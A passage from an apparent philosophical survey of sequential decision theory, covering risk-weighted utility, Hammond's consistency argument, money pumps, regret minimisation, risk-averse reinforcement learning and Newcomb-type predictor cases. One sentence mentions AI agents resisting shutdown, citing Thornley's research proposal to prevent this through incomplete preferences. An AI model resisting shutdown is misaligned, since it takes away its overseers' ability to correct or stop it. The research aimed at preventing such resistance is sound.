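REU = u₁ + r(P₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) · (u₃ − u₂) + …
```

- u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on are the utilities of the outcomes, from worst to best.
- P₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better, P₃ the probability of getting u₃ or better, and so on.
- r is the risk function, which turns the probability of doing at least that well into a weight. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, the agent gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability.

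Suppose that r(p) is p to the power 1.3 and that utility equals dollars. The plan to take the sure sum is worth 2,400. The plan to gamble is worth

```
at the start:               0.99^1.3 × 2,400 + 0.33^1.3 × 100 ≈ 2,392.5
once the draw is 1 to 34:   (33/34)^1.3 × 2,500               ≈ 2,404.8
```

So the agent plans to take the sure sum, but if it hears that the ticket is 34 or lower, it prefers to gamble. An agent that maximised expected dollars would gamble in both cases.

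The gamble risks $2,400 to gain $100, so it is worth taking only if the gain gets more than 24 times the weight of the loss. By probability alone the ratio is 33 to 1, because 33 tickets win and one loses. At the start, the agent gives the gain a weight of 0.237 and the loss a weight of 0.013, a ratio of about 18. After the announcement, the weights are 0.962 and 0.038, a ratio of about 25. The ratio rises because the announcement raises the chance of winning from 0.33 to nearly 1, and the risk function reduces a probability of 0.33 by more than a quarter but a probability near 1 by very little.

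A naive agent plans to take the sure sum but then gambles. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will gamble, so it values its position at 2,392.5 from the start. It should pay up to $7.49 for a bond that forces it to take the sure sum. A resolute agent takes the sure sum without a bond. A wise agent can do the same only if it values following its adopted plan at more than the $4.84 by which gambling looks better at the later node.

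Someone could exploit the naive agent if it starts out committed to the gamble. It will pay $5 to switch to the sure sum and then, if the official announces a low ticket, $4 to switch back. It ends up $5 or $9 worse off than if it had kept the gamble throughout. The sophisticated agent avoids this by refusing the first switch unless it is binding. But it would also pay to avoid free evidence, since choosing before the announcement gives it 2,400 and choosing afterwards gives it only 2,392.5. Good's theorem doesn't apply to this agent because it assumes an expected-utility maximiser.

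### Hammond's argument

Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that such troubles show that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, restates his argument as a theorem, whose premises are:

1. Ordering: the agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never run in a circle.
2. Continuity: if the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, some mixture of P and R is better than Q and some other mixture is worse.
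3. Reduction: the agent values a plan exactly as it would value a single gamble with the same final outcomes and probabilities.
4. Separability: the choice at a node depends only on what can still happen from there. Hammond calls this consequentialism.
5. Dynamic consistency: the agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start.

Together they imply independence, which requires that if an agent prefers P to Q, it also prefers a 34% chance of P to a 34% chance of Q when the remaining 66% gives the same outcome in both cases. Independence, ordering and continuity together imply that the agent maximizes expected utility.

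A second lottery shows how the premises conflict. It is the same as the first, except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing. At the start, the agent values the plan to gamble at 0.33^1.3 × 2,500 ≈ 591.6 and the plan to take the sure sum at 0.34^1.3 × 2,400 ≈ 590.4. By reduction, it should therefore plan to gamble in this lottery and to take the sure sum in the first one. Dynamic consistency requires it to carry out both plans. But after a low ticket, the remaining possibilities are the same in both lotteries, so separability requires the same choice in both. An agent with these preferences must therefore violate reduction, dynamic consistency or separability.

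A sophisticated agent keeps separability but gives up dynamic consistency, so it will sometimes have to settle for a plan other than the best one.

McClennen gives up separability. His resolute agent takes the sure sum in the first lottery because it planned to, even though it would turn the sum down if it faced the same choice without that history.

Mark Machina also gives up separability, but he doesn't think the agent needs any resolve. In his example, as Etchart-Vincent retells it, a mother has one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the gift, so she should toss again. She answers that he has had his chance. Machina thinks an agent that breaks independence, like the mother, cares about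 the risks it has already run, so it still wants to follow its plan when it reaches the later node.

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, doesn't accept separability as a general rule either, but he lets wise agents choose only among the plans they expect to carry out. If adopting a plan has too little influence on their later choices, they can't choose the plan that ranks first under reduction, and dynamic consistency fails as it does for a sophisticated agent.

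Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, accept the mother's answer because a second toss after Abigail's win would have given Benjamin a three-quarters chance overall, and the first toss would no longer have been fair. They don't think this explanation carries over to the Allais case. Someone who prefers the sure sum because it removes all risk can remove all risk at the later node, whatever the other 66 tickets would have paid. She should therefore take the sure sum in both lotteries. She should plan to do so even in the second, although she would gamble if she had to choose once and for all before the draw. She gives up reduction because she cares about when the uncertainty ends.

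Their argument fits people who want certainty for its own sake, but the agent with the exponent of 1.3 prefers to gamble at the later node in both lotteries. It too could give up reduction, by valuing that node at 2,404.8 and applying the formula again at the start. It would then value the first lottery at 2,400 + 0.34^1.3 × 4.84 ≈ 2,401.2, so it would plan to gamble and then do so. But it would now value the same chances of the same prizes at 2,392.5 in one draw and at 2,401.2 in two stages.

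Hammond's theorem shows what an Allais agent has to give up, but it can't show that giving it up is a mistake. Machina's case against separability is convincing for a mother who cares about fairness, but less so for a lottery player, who would have to explain why tickets that can no longer be drawn should make $2,400 a safer choice. Bradley and Stefánsson report that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophisticated choice. Etchart-Vincent cites two experiments in which people tended to respect separability and abandon their plans.

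### Whether the better plan was available

Rachael Briggs uses the sophisticated agent's dislike of information to object to Buchak's theory. In Briggs's version of the first lottery, the agent can either commit now to the sure $2,400 or accept $5 to wait for the announcement before choosing. It predicts that it will gamble if it waits. Waiting is therefore worth 2,392.5 + 5 = 2,397.5 at the start, so the agent commits and gets $2,400. Waiting and then taking the sure sum would have given it $2,405 whatever the ticket. Briggs concludes that the agent chose a plan that is worse in every case than another available plan.

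Buchak agrees that choosing such a plan would be irrational if the better one were available, but denies that the better plan is available. The agent can wait, and later it can take the sure sum, but it cannot choose both at any one time. Briggs replies that a series of choices can be available even if the agent could not make them all at a single moment.

Buchak thinks this answer mixes two views of what an agent is. If an agent is a series of separate selves, as on Hedden's time-slice view, sophisticated choice makes sense, but no self has the $2,405 plan among its options. If the agent is a single thing that lasts through time, the plan is among its options, but it has no reason to treat its later choices as fixed, and it should choose resolutely.

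The separate selves are like two players in a game who would both prefer the $2,405 outcome to the one they reach. On the standard view in game theory, neither acted irrationally, because each did the best it could given what the other would do.

This is a good answer to the charge that a particular choice was irrational, but it doesn't remove the loss, and Buchak accepts that her theory has a drawback. Anyone who combines her theory with sophisticated choice must give up the requirement that an agent do well by its own standards over time.

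Briggs also objects on practical grounds that, for Buchak's agent, the value of one part of a problem can depend on what happens in the rest. An expected-utility maximiser can work out what each part is worth and then forget the details. For example, someone deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping can find one value for "cursed" and one for "not cursed".

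Buchak replies that her agent can still separate the parts if no outcome outside a part falls between that part's best and worst outcomes. Every cursed yogurt is worse than every uncursed one, so the agent can divide the problem by curse, but not by topping. In the first lottery, tickets 1 to 34 pay either $0 or $2,500, and the other tickets pay $2,400. Because $2,400 lies between those two amounts, the agent can't put a fixed value on the gamble on tickets 1 to 34 without looking at the rest of the lottery.

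Richard Pettigrew has argued that Buchak's agents maximise expected utility after all, if the description of each outcome includes the option that produced it. He gives each outcome described this way a new utility, chosen so that the option's expected utility equals its original risk-weighted value. Buchak shows that these new utilities can rank outcomes oddly. For an agent whose risk function is p squared, an option with outcomes worth 3, 5, 5 and 6 gets new utilities of 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome now ranks last. Subtracting 3 from every original utility makes no difference to the agent's preferences, but the new utilities become 0, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.2, so the worst outcome ranks last. It is hard to see how these utilities could measure what the agent wants if their order can change while the agent's preferences stay the same.

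### Money pumps and foresight

Agents whose preferences run in a circle also violate Hammond's ordering premise. Rabinowicz gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, X, Y and Z, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. The buyer can't distinguish very similar shades. Comparing two boxes at a time, she sees that Y has a nicer blue ball than X, that Z has a nicer green ball than Y, and that X has a nicer red ball than Z. In each comparison, the other two colours look the same to her. So she prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z.

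The classic objection is that a trader can use her as a money pump. She owns X and pays $1 to swap it for Y, $1 to swap Y for Z, and $1 to swap Z for X. She then owns X again and is $3 poorer.

The pump works on a buyer who doesn't know which offers are coming, but anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more. In a fair test, she knows the trader's whole plan and can reason backwards from the last offer. She would accept the third offer, because she prefers X to Z. At the second offer she therefore compares keeping Y, having paid $1, with ending up with X, having paid $3, and she refuses. At the first offer she expects to keep Y, so she accepts. The pump stops after this one trade, in which she pays $1 for a box she prefers.

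For some years many philosophers, including Rabinowicz, thought that foresight protected such agents in general. Rabinowicz later found a money pump that works on a buyer with full foresight. The trader makes three offers, as before, but if she refuses one, he repeats it at the next stage. At the last stage she will accept any offer he makes, because she prefers the box offered to her own and no more offers follow. At the second stage she knows she will trade at the last stage whether or not she trades now. Refusing would leave her one step behind in the circle, with a box she likes less, so she accepts. At the first stage, accepting leads to three trades, which give her X for $3, and refusing leads to two, which give her Z for $2. She prefers X even at the higher price, so she trades all three times and pays $3 for a box she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

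A resolute buyer avoids the money pump by choosing a result at the outset and sticking to it, provided she can choose among all the results at once. Only some cyclic preferences allow this choice. If she finds each result unacceptable compared with another, she can't settle on a plan to stick to.

Rabinowicz concludes that agents with foresight can be vulnerable, but he denies that this makes their preferences irrational. He compares the buyer to someone who expects to be brainwashed into doubting a true claim. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that the brainwashing will succeed and lower her probability for the claim to 1/2, although even then the claim would be 3/4 likely by her present judgment. A bookmaker sells her two bets that she considers fair:

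- a bet that the brainwashing succeeds, which costs 1 and pays 5;
- a bet on the claim, which costs 15 and pays 20, with a refund if the brainwashing fails.

If the brainwashing fails, she loses 1. If it succeeds, she gains 4 on one bet but loses 5 on the other by selling it back for 10, so she still loses 1 overall. Yet she is right not to trust her later judgment. Foreseeing this won't prevent the loss if the bookmaker will make his later offer whatever she does now and adds a small reward to each bet.

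One could object that the ornament buyer expects no such damage to her mind. Her later selves will have the same preferences she has now, so she can't blame the loss on them. Rabinowicz answers that controlling one's choices over time is a useful ability, not a requirement of rationality. A husband and wife who share their money but decide separately can also lose it to a clever trader, even if there is nothing wrong with either one's preferences.

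Etchart-Vincent doubts that money pumps matter much in practice, because traders competing to exploit the same people would drive the profit from each person towards zero, and because people who noticed their losses would stop trading. The second reason doesn't apply to the ornament buyer, who sees the losses coming and trades anyway.

### Options the agent cannot rank

The ordering premise also requires that an agent can compare any two options. The walker in the Lake District who has no idea how likely rain is can't do this. She prefers her friend's coat to her own waterproof, which is one point worse in any weather, but she can't rank wearing neither against either of them. She isn't indifferent between wearing neither and taking the waterproof, because if she were, she would have to prefer the coat to wearing neither.

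An agent like this seems open to a two-step pump. The walker has the coat. Someone offers to take it back, and she may agree because she doesn't prefer having it to going without. Someone then offers her the waterproof, which she may also accept. If she makes both trades, she has swapped the coat for something one point worse in any weather.

This money pump is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences. The ornament buyer wants to make each trade, whereas the walker's preferences allow her to make both trades but also to refuse them. Whether the walker loses depends on what she does when her preferences don't settle the choice.

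She can protect herself by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the coat, she refuses the waterproof and goes without. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has defended this policy as part of a proposal to give AI agents incomplete preferences so that they won't resist shutdown, and Sami Petersen has developed a formal version. The policy is much less demanding than resolute choice. The television viewer had to stop when she wanted to continue, but the walker doesn't prefer the waterproof to going without, so she loses nothing by her own standards at the time if she refuses it. Thoma's exception for agents whose deeper concerns leave a choice open supports a policy of this kind.

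The policy does break separability. Another walker who was never offered a coat may take her waterproof at the same node, with the same options. Someone who thinks that only present beliefs and preferences count will object that the coat is gone and should make no difference. But a defense of the pump that relies on separability shows only that it is risky to combine separability with incomplete preferences. An agent could keep the incomplete preferences and drop separability, as McClennen's agents do.

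Another worry is that the policy might gradually turn incomplete preferences into complete ones. After refusing the coat, the walker acts as if she preferred going without to the waterproof. After many offers, she might have refused so many options that her past refusals determined nearly every later choice. Her behaviour would still depend on the order of the offers, unlike that of an agent with a fixed ranking. But someone who designed an agent to leave certain options unranked would want to know how long the agent keeps treating them that way in practice.

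The simple version also fails when chance comes into the plan. Suppose the friend offers to toss a fair coin tonight. On heads she will lend the walker the coat. On tails the walker will go without it but get a flask of tea, which makes any walk 1 point better. The walker declines, watches the toss anyway, and goes without anything on heads and takes her waterproof on tails. The results are:

| | Heads: rain, dry | Tails: rain, dry | Average: rain, dry |
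|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the friend's offer | 11, 16 | 6, 21 | 8.5, 18.5 |
| Decline, then choose as described | 5, 20 | 10, 15 | 7.5, 17.5 |

If the coin lands heads, going without a coat is not worse than the coat she would have had. If it lands tails, the waterproof is not worse than going without and having tea. She has kept to the policy either way, but judged before the toss, her plan is one point worse than the offer in either weather. To avoid this, she has to compare whole plans, as Petersen's version does, and then keep to one that isn't worse than any other. She then has to list the plans, which backward induction was meant to make unnecessary.

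### Procedures that give up separability

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, looks for methods that keep some of that saving for agents who don't maximise expected utility. He begins with a case of ambiguity, where the agent doesn't know the probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes bets with unknown chances, so it prefers a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn to one that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn.

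Someone now offers the agent a choice between two arrangements. In the first, a coin toss decides its bet, black on heads and yellow on tails, and it gets $1 on top of any winnings. The toss makes its chance of winning exactly one third, however many black balls there are. In the second, the agent sees the toss and then chooses between red with no bonus and the coin's colour with a $2 bonus. Once the coin has landed, the chance of that colour is unknown again, so the agent would take red. The agent foresees this, so it accepts the first arrangement. It could have had the same bets with a $2 bonus if it had trusted itself to follow the coin.

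Jaffray's remedy is for the later selves to obey an earlier plan as long as it doesn't cost them too much. The procedure has four steps:

1. Assign several different sets of positive weights to the possible events, as if they were probabilities. For each set, use ordinary backward induction to find the plan with the highest expected gain. No other plan can do at least as well as one of these in every case and better in some.
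2. Cut the tree down to the branches these plans use.
3. Working backwards, find the plan each later self likes best, and keep any other that it values at most a fixed amount less.
4. Let each earlier self choose its favourite among the plans that all later selves tolerate.

In the first lottery, taking the sure sum and gambling both pass the first two steps. At the later node, the sure sum is worth $4.84 less to the agent than the gamble. If the later self will accept a loss of up to $5, the agent takes the sure sum as planned, but if its limit is $4, the agent gambles. In longer problems the procedure can fail, because every plan that passes the first two steps may require at least one later self to take a larger loss than it will accept.

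Jaffray also considers a weaker commitment, under which each self takes only steps that belong to at least one undominated plan, meaning a plan that is not beaten in this way. This stops money pumps and prevents the agent from paying to avoid information. But the agent can still combine steps from different undominated plans into a dominated plan.

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, study agents that choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between what the agent gets and the most it could have got in the same circumstances. These agents may entertain several sets of probabilities at once and trust some more than others, but the first example needs no probabilities. A student has an exam in two days that may be hard or easy. With numbers that fit Halpern and Leung's conditions:

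| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Play, then study | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Play both days | 3 | 9 | 9 |

She plays on the first day and intends to study on the second. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she leaves that plan out of the comparison, the most she could have got from a hard exam falls from 12 to 5. Her largest regret is then 4 if she studies and 2 if she plays, so she plays again. If she keeps that plan in the comparison, her largest regret is 7 if she studies and 9 if she plays, so she studies as she intended.

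Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that learns nothing new and always measures regret against its original list of plans never reverses its preferences in this way. If it does learn something, it still needs the original list, and its beliefs must also allow it to calculate its overall regret from its regret after each thing it might learn. An agent with a single set of probabilities always meets this condition, but one that uses several sets at once may not. Keeping lost options in the comparison stops the student from procrastinating.

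Designers of reinforcement-learning programs face a similar choice when they want a program to avoid disasters. A common target is the average result over the worst cases, such as the worst 5% or the worst half. This average is called conditional value at risk, and it is a special case of Buchak's formula. For the worst half, the risk function is zero up to a probability of 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1.

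Suppose a coding agent tries to maximize its average result over the worst half of outcomes, measured by probability. There is a one in four chance that the server will fail, which makes the result 0. If the server doesn't fail, the agent chooses between a cautious rewrite worth 60 and an ambitious one worth 100 with probability 2/3 and 50 with probability 1/3.

| | Worst half, judged from the start | Worst half, judged once the server has held |
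|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 | 60 |
| Ambitious | 25 | 66.7 |

Out of twelve ambitious runs, three end at 0, three at 50 and six at 100, so the worst six average 25. Once the server has held, the runs that end at 0 are ruled out, and the 50s make up a third of the remaining nine. The worst half then includes some of the 100s, so the ambitious rewrite looks better.

A designer can apply the target again at every step, which makes backward induction easy. The program assigns 66.7 to the later node and 33.3 to the start, compared with 30 for the cautious plan. It chooses the ambitious rewrite and keeps to its plan, but the worst half of its runs averages 25, not 33.3.

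If the designer wants the best worst half over whole runs, the program needs a fixed threshold. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that the average over the worst fraction α of results is

```
max over b of [ b − (1/α) × average of max(b − Z, 0) ]
```

where Z is the result and b is a threshold. For any fixed b, the program only has to maximise an average in which it pays a penalty for falling short of b, so backward induction works again. The program solves the problem for different thresholds and keeps the best answer. In this example b is 60, which gives 30 for the cautious plan and 25 for the ambitious one. At the later node the program still measures shortfalls from 60. The ambitious rewrite falls 10 short a third of the time and the cautious one never does, so it stays cautious.

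If rewards arrive along the way, the description of the situation must also include how much the program has collected so far. The threshold then acts as a resolution, which works only if the later self keeps it. If the program recalculates the threshold after the server has held up, it will switch to the ambitious rewrite.

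## Later choices that someone has predicted

Every tree so far has assumed act-state independence, so what happened at the chance nodes did not depend on what the agent would choose afterwards. That assumption fails when someone has predicted the agent's choices and acted on the prediction. Programs are easier to predict than people because the predictor can study their code. In such cases, an agent may have stable tastes, maximise expected utility and update by conditioning, and still find that its later self will abandon the best plan.

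### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard case in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is almost always right puts the $1 million in the opaque box if she expects the agent to one-box, and leaves it empty if she expects two-boxing.

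Evidential decision theory treats the act as evidence about what is in the box. Gallow describes an evidential agent as choosing the act it would be most glad to learn that it had chosen. The agent values an act by averaging the payoffs across the ways the world might be, weighting each by its probability given that the agent performs the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the evidential agent takes one box.

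Causal decision theory takes the same kind of average but weights each result by how likely it would be if the agent were to perform the act. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whether that box is full or empty, and the causal agent takes both. One-boxers usually leave richer, but Schwarz attributes this to the predictor, who gives evidential agents a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and causal agents a choice between nothing and $1,000.

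### Paying to stay ignorant

Gallow adds an earlier step in a case called Pay for Ignorance. An agent wants only paperclips and values each one equally. Yesterday a predictor analysed its program, and if she predicted that it would give up one paperclip at stage 2, she awarded it 100 paperclips in advance. At stage 1, the agent can give up 90 paperclips or keep them. If it keeps them, she tells it her prediction before stage 2; otherwise she doesn't. At stage 2, it can give up one paperclip or refuse.

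```
□ stage 1
├── give up 90 ── □ ─┬─ pay 1 .... 9 if she foresaw paying, −91 if not
│                    └─ refuse .. 10 if she foresaw paying, −90 if not
└── keep 90 ── ○ she reveals the prediction
               ├── paying ──── □ ─┬─ pay 1 ....  99
               │                  └─ refuse ... 100
               └── refusing ── □ ─┬─ pay 1 ....  −1
                                  └─ refuse ...   0
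```

If the agent keeps the 90 paperclips and then pays one, it ends up with 99, because the predictor will have foreseen the payment. A sophisticated evidential agent doesn't take this path. It reasons backward from stage 2 of this branch, where it will already know the prediction and paying can no longer be evidence of a favorable one. Refusing then yields 100 instead of 99, or 0 instead of −1, so the agent expects to refuse at both nodes. The predictor will have foreseen the refusal, so keeping the 90 yields 0. If the agent gives up the 90, stage 2 is a Newcomb problem. Paying is then evidence that it will get the 100 paperclips, so it would pay and end up with 9. The agent therefore gives up the 90, since 9 is more than 0.

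The agent's distrust of its later self affects its reasoning at the two nodes where it wrote "refuse". Suppose instead that it assigned probability q to paying after it hears the prediction, and that the predictor foresees what it will do. Keeping the 90 would then be worth 99q paperclips in expectation, so the agent should keep them if q is above one eleventh. If the agent could bind itself to pay at stage 2, and the predictor would have foreseen this too, doing so would be worth up to 90 paperclips.

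This later self wants the same things as the earlier self, makes no mistakes and knows more, unlike the television viewer after her first episode. A resolute agent would keep the 90, give up the one and collect 99, even though by then it would expect one more paperclip from refusing.

The agent also pays to avoid free evidence. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the theorem's proof assumes that each piece of evidence has a fixed probability. Here, the probability of hearing each prediction depends on how the agent would respond to it.

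A causal agent would refuse at every node of this tree. It sees no benefit in ignorance, so it keeps the 90 and ends up with nothing.

### Newcomb Insurance

Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* presents a counterexample to causal decision theory, which Schwarz analyzes in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was correct. Betting that it was correct wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

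| Pair of acts | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated causal agent first considers the bet. It should bet that the predictor was right if it is more than 75% sure of this, and it is almost certain, so it will take the bet. Given that, it compares its options for the boxes. If p is its probability that she predicted one box, then one-boxing is worth 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75, and two-boxing is worth 25, so one-boxing is better if p is above one half. The agent will think p is high if it expects to one-box and low if it expects to two-box, so it does whichever it expects to do.

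Either way, the agent ends up in the first or third row of the table. Whatever the prediction was, the fourth row pays $50 more than the first, and the second pays $50 more than the third. An agent that changes both its choice of boxes and its bet wins or loses the bet exactly as before, but it ends up with $50 more because the bet against the predictor has better terms.

Ahmed uses this to argue against the usual case for two-boxing, which is that an agent shouldn't choose an act if it knows that a particular alternative would leave it better off. He thinks that whatever supports this principle for single acts supports it equally for sequences of acts. Causal agents violate the principle for sequences, so he concludes that they can't use it to defend two-boxing.

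Ahmed doesn't recommend the fourth row. An agent that reliably took both boxes and bet against the predictor would find the box empty, lose the bet and finish with a $25 loss. An evidential agent takes one box, bets that the predictor was right and expects $125. It would choose the same pair if it compared all four at once. The first row is a problem only for someone who thinks the agent should choose by comparing payoffs within each column.

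Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer found a case in which a causal agent pays to avoid its own later choice, much as Gallow's evidential agent does. Their paper, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), presents it as a way to take money from such agents. As Schwarz describes the case in *More troublesome sequential choices*, a buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither, and a reliable predictor has put $3 in each box she thought the buyer would leave. At least one box must contain $3, so a causal agent gives some box at least an even chance of holding the money, values it at $1.50 or more, and buys it. If the predictor is right three times in four, the box the agent buys contains $3 only a quarter of the time, and the agent loses 25 cents on average. It will therefore pay 20 cents beforehand to avoid the offer if it can, although it could have turned down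 both boxes for nothing.

### What the agent controls

Schwarz doesn't think Newcomb Insurance undermines the case for two-boxing. The principle for single acts is plausible because an agent should make the most of the situation it is in. But at the first stage the agent controls only how many boxes it takes, and it should treat its later bet like another person's act. He compares the two stages to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Similarly, the agent in the first row can reach the fourth row only by changing both its choice of boxes and its bet. If the predictor expected one-boxing, changing only the bet lowers the agent's total from $125 to $75, and changing only the boxes lowers it to $25.

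This answers the charge that one of the two acts was a mistake, much as Buchak's reply to Briggs did. But the comparison with two prisoners is weaker than it looks, because the prisoners want different things, whereas both stages of the agent want the same total. The agent also learns nothing between the two choices except what it has just done. Schwarz accepts that one would expect planning and acting to agree under these conditions, and that it is strange for the right bet to depend on whether the agent makes the two choices together or one after the other.

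His explanation is that an agent choosing its boxes and its bet at once can't settle on any of the four combinations. If it leans towards one-boxing, it should expect $100 in the box, and then two-boxing and betting against the predictor looks best. If it leans towards two-boxing, it should expect an empty box, and then one-boxing and betting against her looks best. An agent that chooses step by step can settle on one-boxing, because it takes the later bet as given.

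Schwarz then lets the agent decide how many boxes to take by tossing a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee. An agent choosing a whole plan can now choose to toss the coin and bet against the predictor. The box then has an even chance of holding the $100, and the plan is worth $75 on average. An agent choosing step by step still takes one box, bets on the predictor and gets $125. Schwarz concludes that an agent that can bind its later choice shouldn't do so, because having that control is a sign that there is less money in the box.

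That conclusion is odd for a causal theorist, because the coin plan is never worse when the contents of the box are held fixed. If the box is full, both approaches bring $125 on average. If it is empty, the coin plan gains $25 and the other approach loses $75. In Schwarz's preferred version of causal theory, an agent first finds the decisions it could settle on without wanting to change its mind, then picks the one with the highest expected utility, conditional on choosing it. The second step uses an evidential standard, which seems to be the source of his advice against binding.

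A case that Gallow raises in the comments on Schwarz's post is harder to explain away. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the circle. The predictor foresaw which box it would end up with. She left that box empty, put $100 in the next one and put a bill for $100 in the one after that. Suppose the agent has taken A:

| | If it was going to keep A | If it was going to swap |
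|---|---|---|
| Keep A | $0 | −$100 |
| Swap for B | $100 − $60 = $40 | $0 − $60 = −$60 |

Swapping is $40 better in both columns, so the causal agent swaps. The predictor foresaw this, so B is empty and the agent has paid $60 for a box it could have taken for free at the start. The agent can foresee this loss but can't avoid it, because the same thing happens whichever box it takes first. Schwarz can again say that each act was the best one available at the time, but he grants that the case is "still worrying" if the predictor can also foresee what an undecided agent will do.

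### No theory is safe

*Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (Ahmed 2018) traces such losses to one feature of causal theory. When a causal agent chooses an act, it ignores what the act indicates about anything the act doesn't cause. Once it has acted, it uses that information as ordinary evidence in its next decision. In Newcomb Insurance, the agent ignores what taking one box would indicate when it chooses a box, but after taking one box it uses that evidence and is nearly certain how to bet. Ahmed concludes that causal theory is wrong.

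Pay for Ignorance suggests that evidential theory has a similar problem. In *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice*, Rothfus (2024) argues that, given the assumptions about belief that produce these cases, every decision theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates is dynamically inconsistent, so switching between causal and evidential theory doesn't help.

A related result by Daniel Herrmann and Rothfus, *Deference and Decision* (2026), which PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, summarises, concerns these two principles:

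- An agent should never assess its options by the value of events that its evidence has ruled out.
- If an agent knows what a better-informed version of itself would do, it should do the same now.

Herrmann and Rothfus show that no theory can satisfy both principles if it agrees with evidential and causal decision theory wherever those two agree. Gallow's evidential agent breaks the second principle. After giving up the 90 paperclips, it also gives up the one, even though it knows it would refuse to if it heard the prediction, whichever prediction that was.

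One response is to reject the assumptions about belief. Schwarz notes in *A dutch book against CDT?* that some philosophers think an agent should not treat the acts it is deliberating about as evidence about the past. An evidential agent that followed this rule would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and refuse to pay throughout Pay for Ignorance, so it would never buy ignorance. But if the agent has watched the predictor correctly predict what a thousand agents would do, it is hard to see why it should disregard that evidence in its own case once it starts deliberating. Ahmed thinks this supposed special perspective on one's own acts is the source of the problem.

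Schwarz accepts the inconsistency and denies that it is a fault, though this leads to some sure losses. The other options are to change how an agent values a plan or to give up one of the principles.

### Plans as conditionals

A plan for the nodes that follow a piece of news has the form "if I learn this, I'll do that". *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice* (Huttegger and Rothfus, 2021) shows that an evidential agent's consistency depends on what "if" means in such a plan.

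On the simplest reading, which logicians call the material conditional, "if I hear X, I'll do Y" is false only when the agent hears X and doesn't do Y. A plan then amounts to a list of the ways in which things might end. In Pay for Ignorance, the plan to pay after either announcement means that one of two things happens:

- the predictor foresaw paying and the agent pays, for 99;
- the predictor foresaw refusing and the agent pays, for −1.

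Because she is nearly always right, learning that one of these is true makes the first almost certain, so the plan is worth about 99 paperclips. The plan to refuse after either announcement leads to 100 or 0, and 0 is almost certain, so that plan is worth about 0. At the start, the agent therefore ranks paying far above refusing. After either announcement, the ranking reverses because refusing is better by one paperclip.

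Huttegger and Rothfus prefer the indicative reading, on which the agent supposes that it has actually received the news and asks what would be best then. They illustrate it with someone of low self-esteem who is sure that a prestigious law firm won't offer her a job. She thinks the job is good, so in an imagined world where the firm made her an offer, she would do well to accept. But if she actually received an offer, she would conclude that the job was worse than she had thought and prefer to decline. A plan has to cover what she does if the offer actually comes, so on the indicative reading she should plan to decline.

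They also assume that an agent can value the conditionals in a plan one at a time and add up the results. Given this and the indicative reading, they prove that the plan an evidential agent ranks best at the start will still be best at every later node it reaches. They build on Rothfus's earlier result that, on either reading, an evidential agent's ranking of plans changes only after it receives news, never just because it has made a choice. This fits the two cases. In Newcomb Insurance, the evidential agent receives no news between the box and the bet, and it has no trouble. In Pay for Ignorance, the trouble comes with the announcement.

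The proof makes the agent consistent but does not get it the 99 paperclips. On the indicative reading, the agent compares 99 with 100 after one announcement and −1 with 0 after the other, so it already prefers refusing when it makes the plan. It no longer breaks its best plan, because that plan no longer leads to the 99. For someone who thinks a rational agent should end up with the 99, this moves the problem to an earlier point in the tree.

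### Updateless choice

An agent gets the 99 if it picks the policy that looked best before any evidence came in, and then does what that policy prescribes for the evidence it has. Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind on the forum LessWrong in 2009 and called it updateless decision theory. The agent still responds to evidence, since a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. But it still weighs policies by its original probabilities, called its prior, and so counts possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. When nobody has predicted its choices, this usually makes no difference, as with the walker and her six plans.

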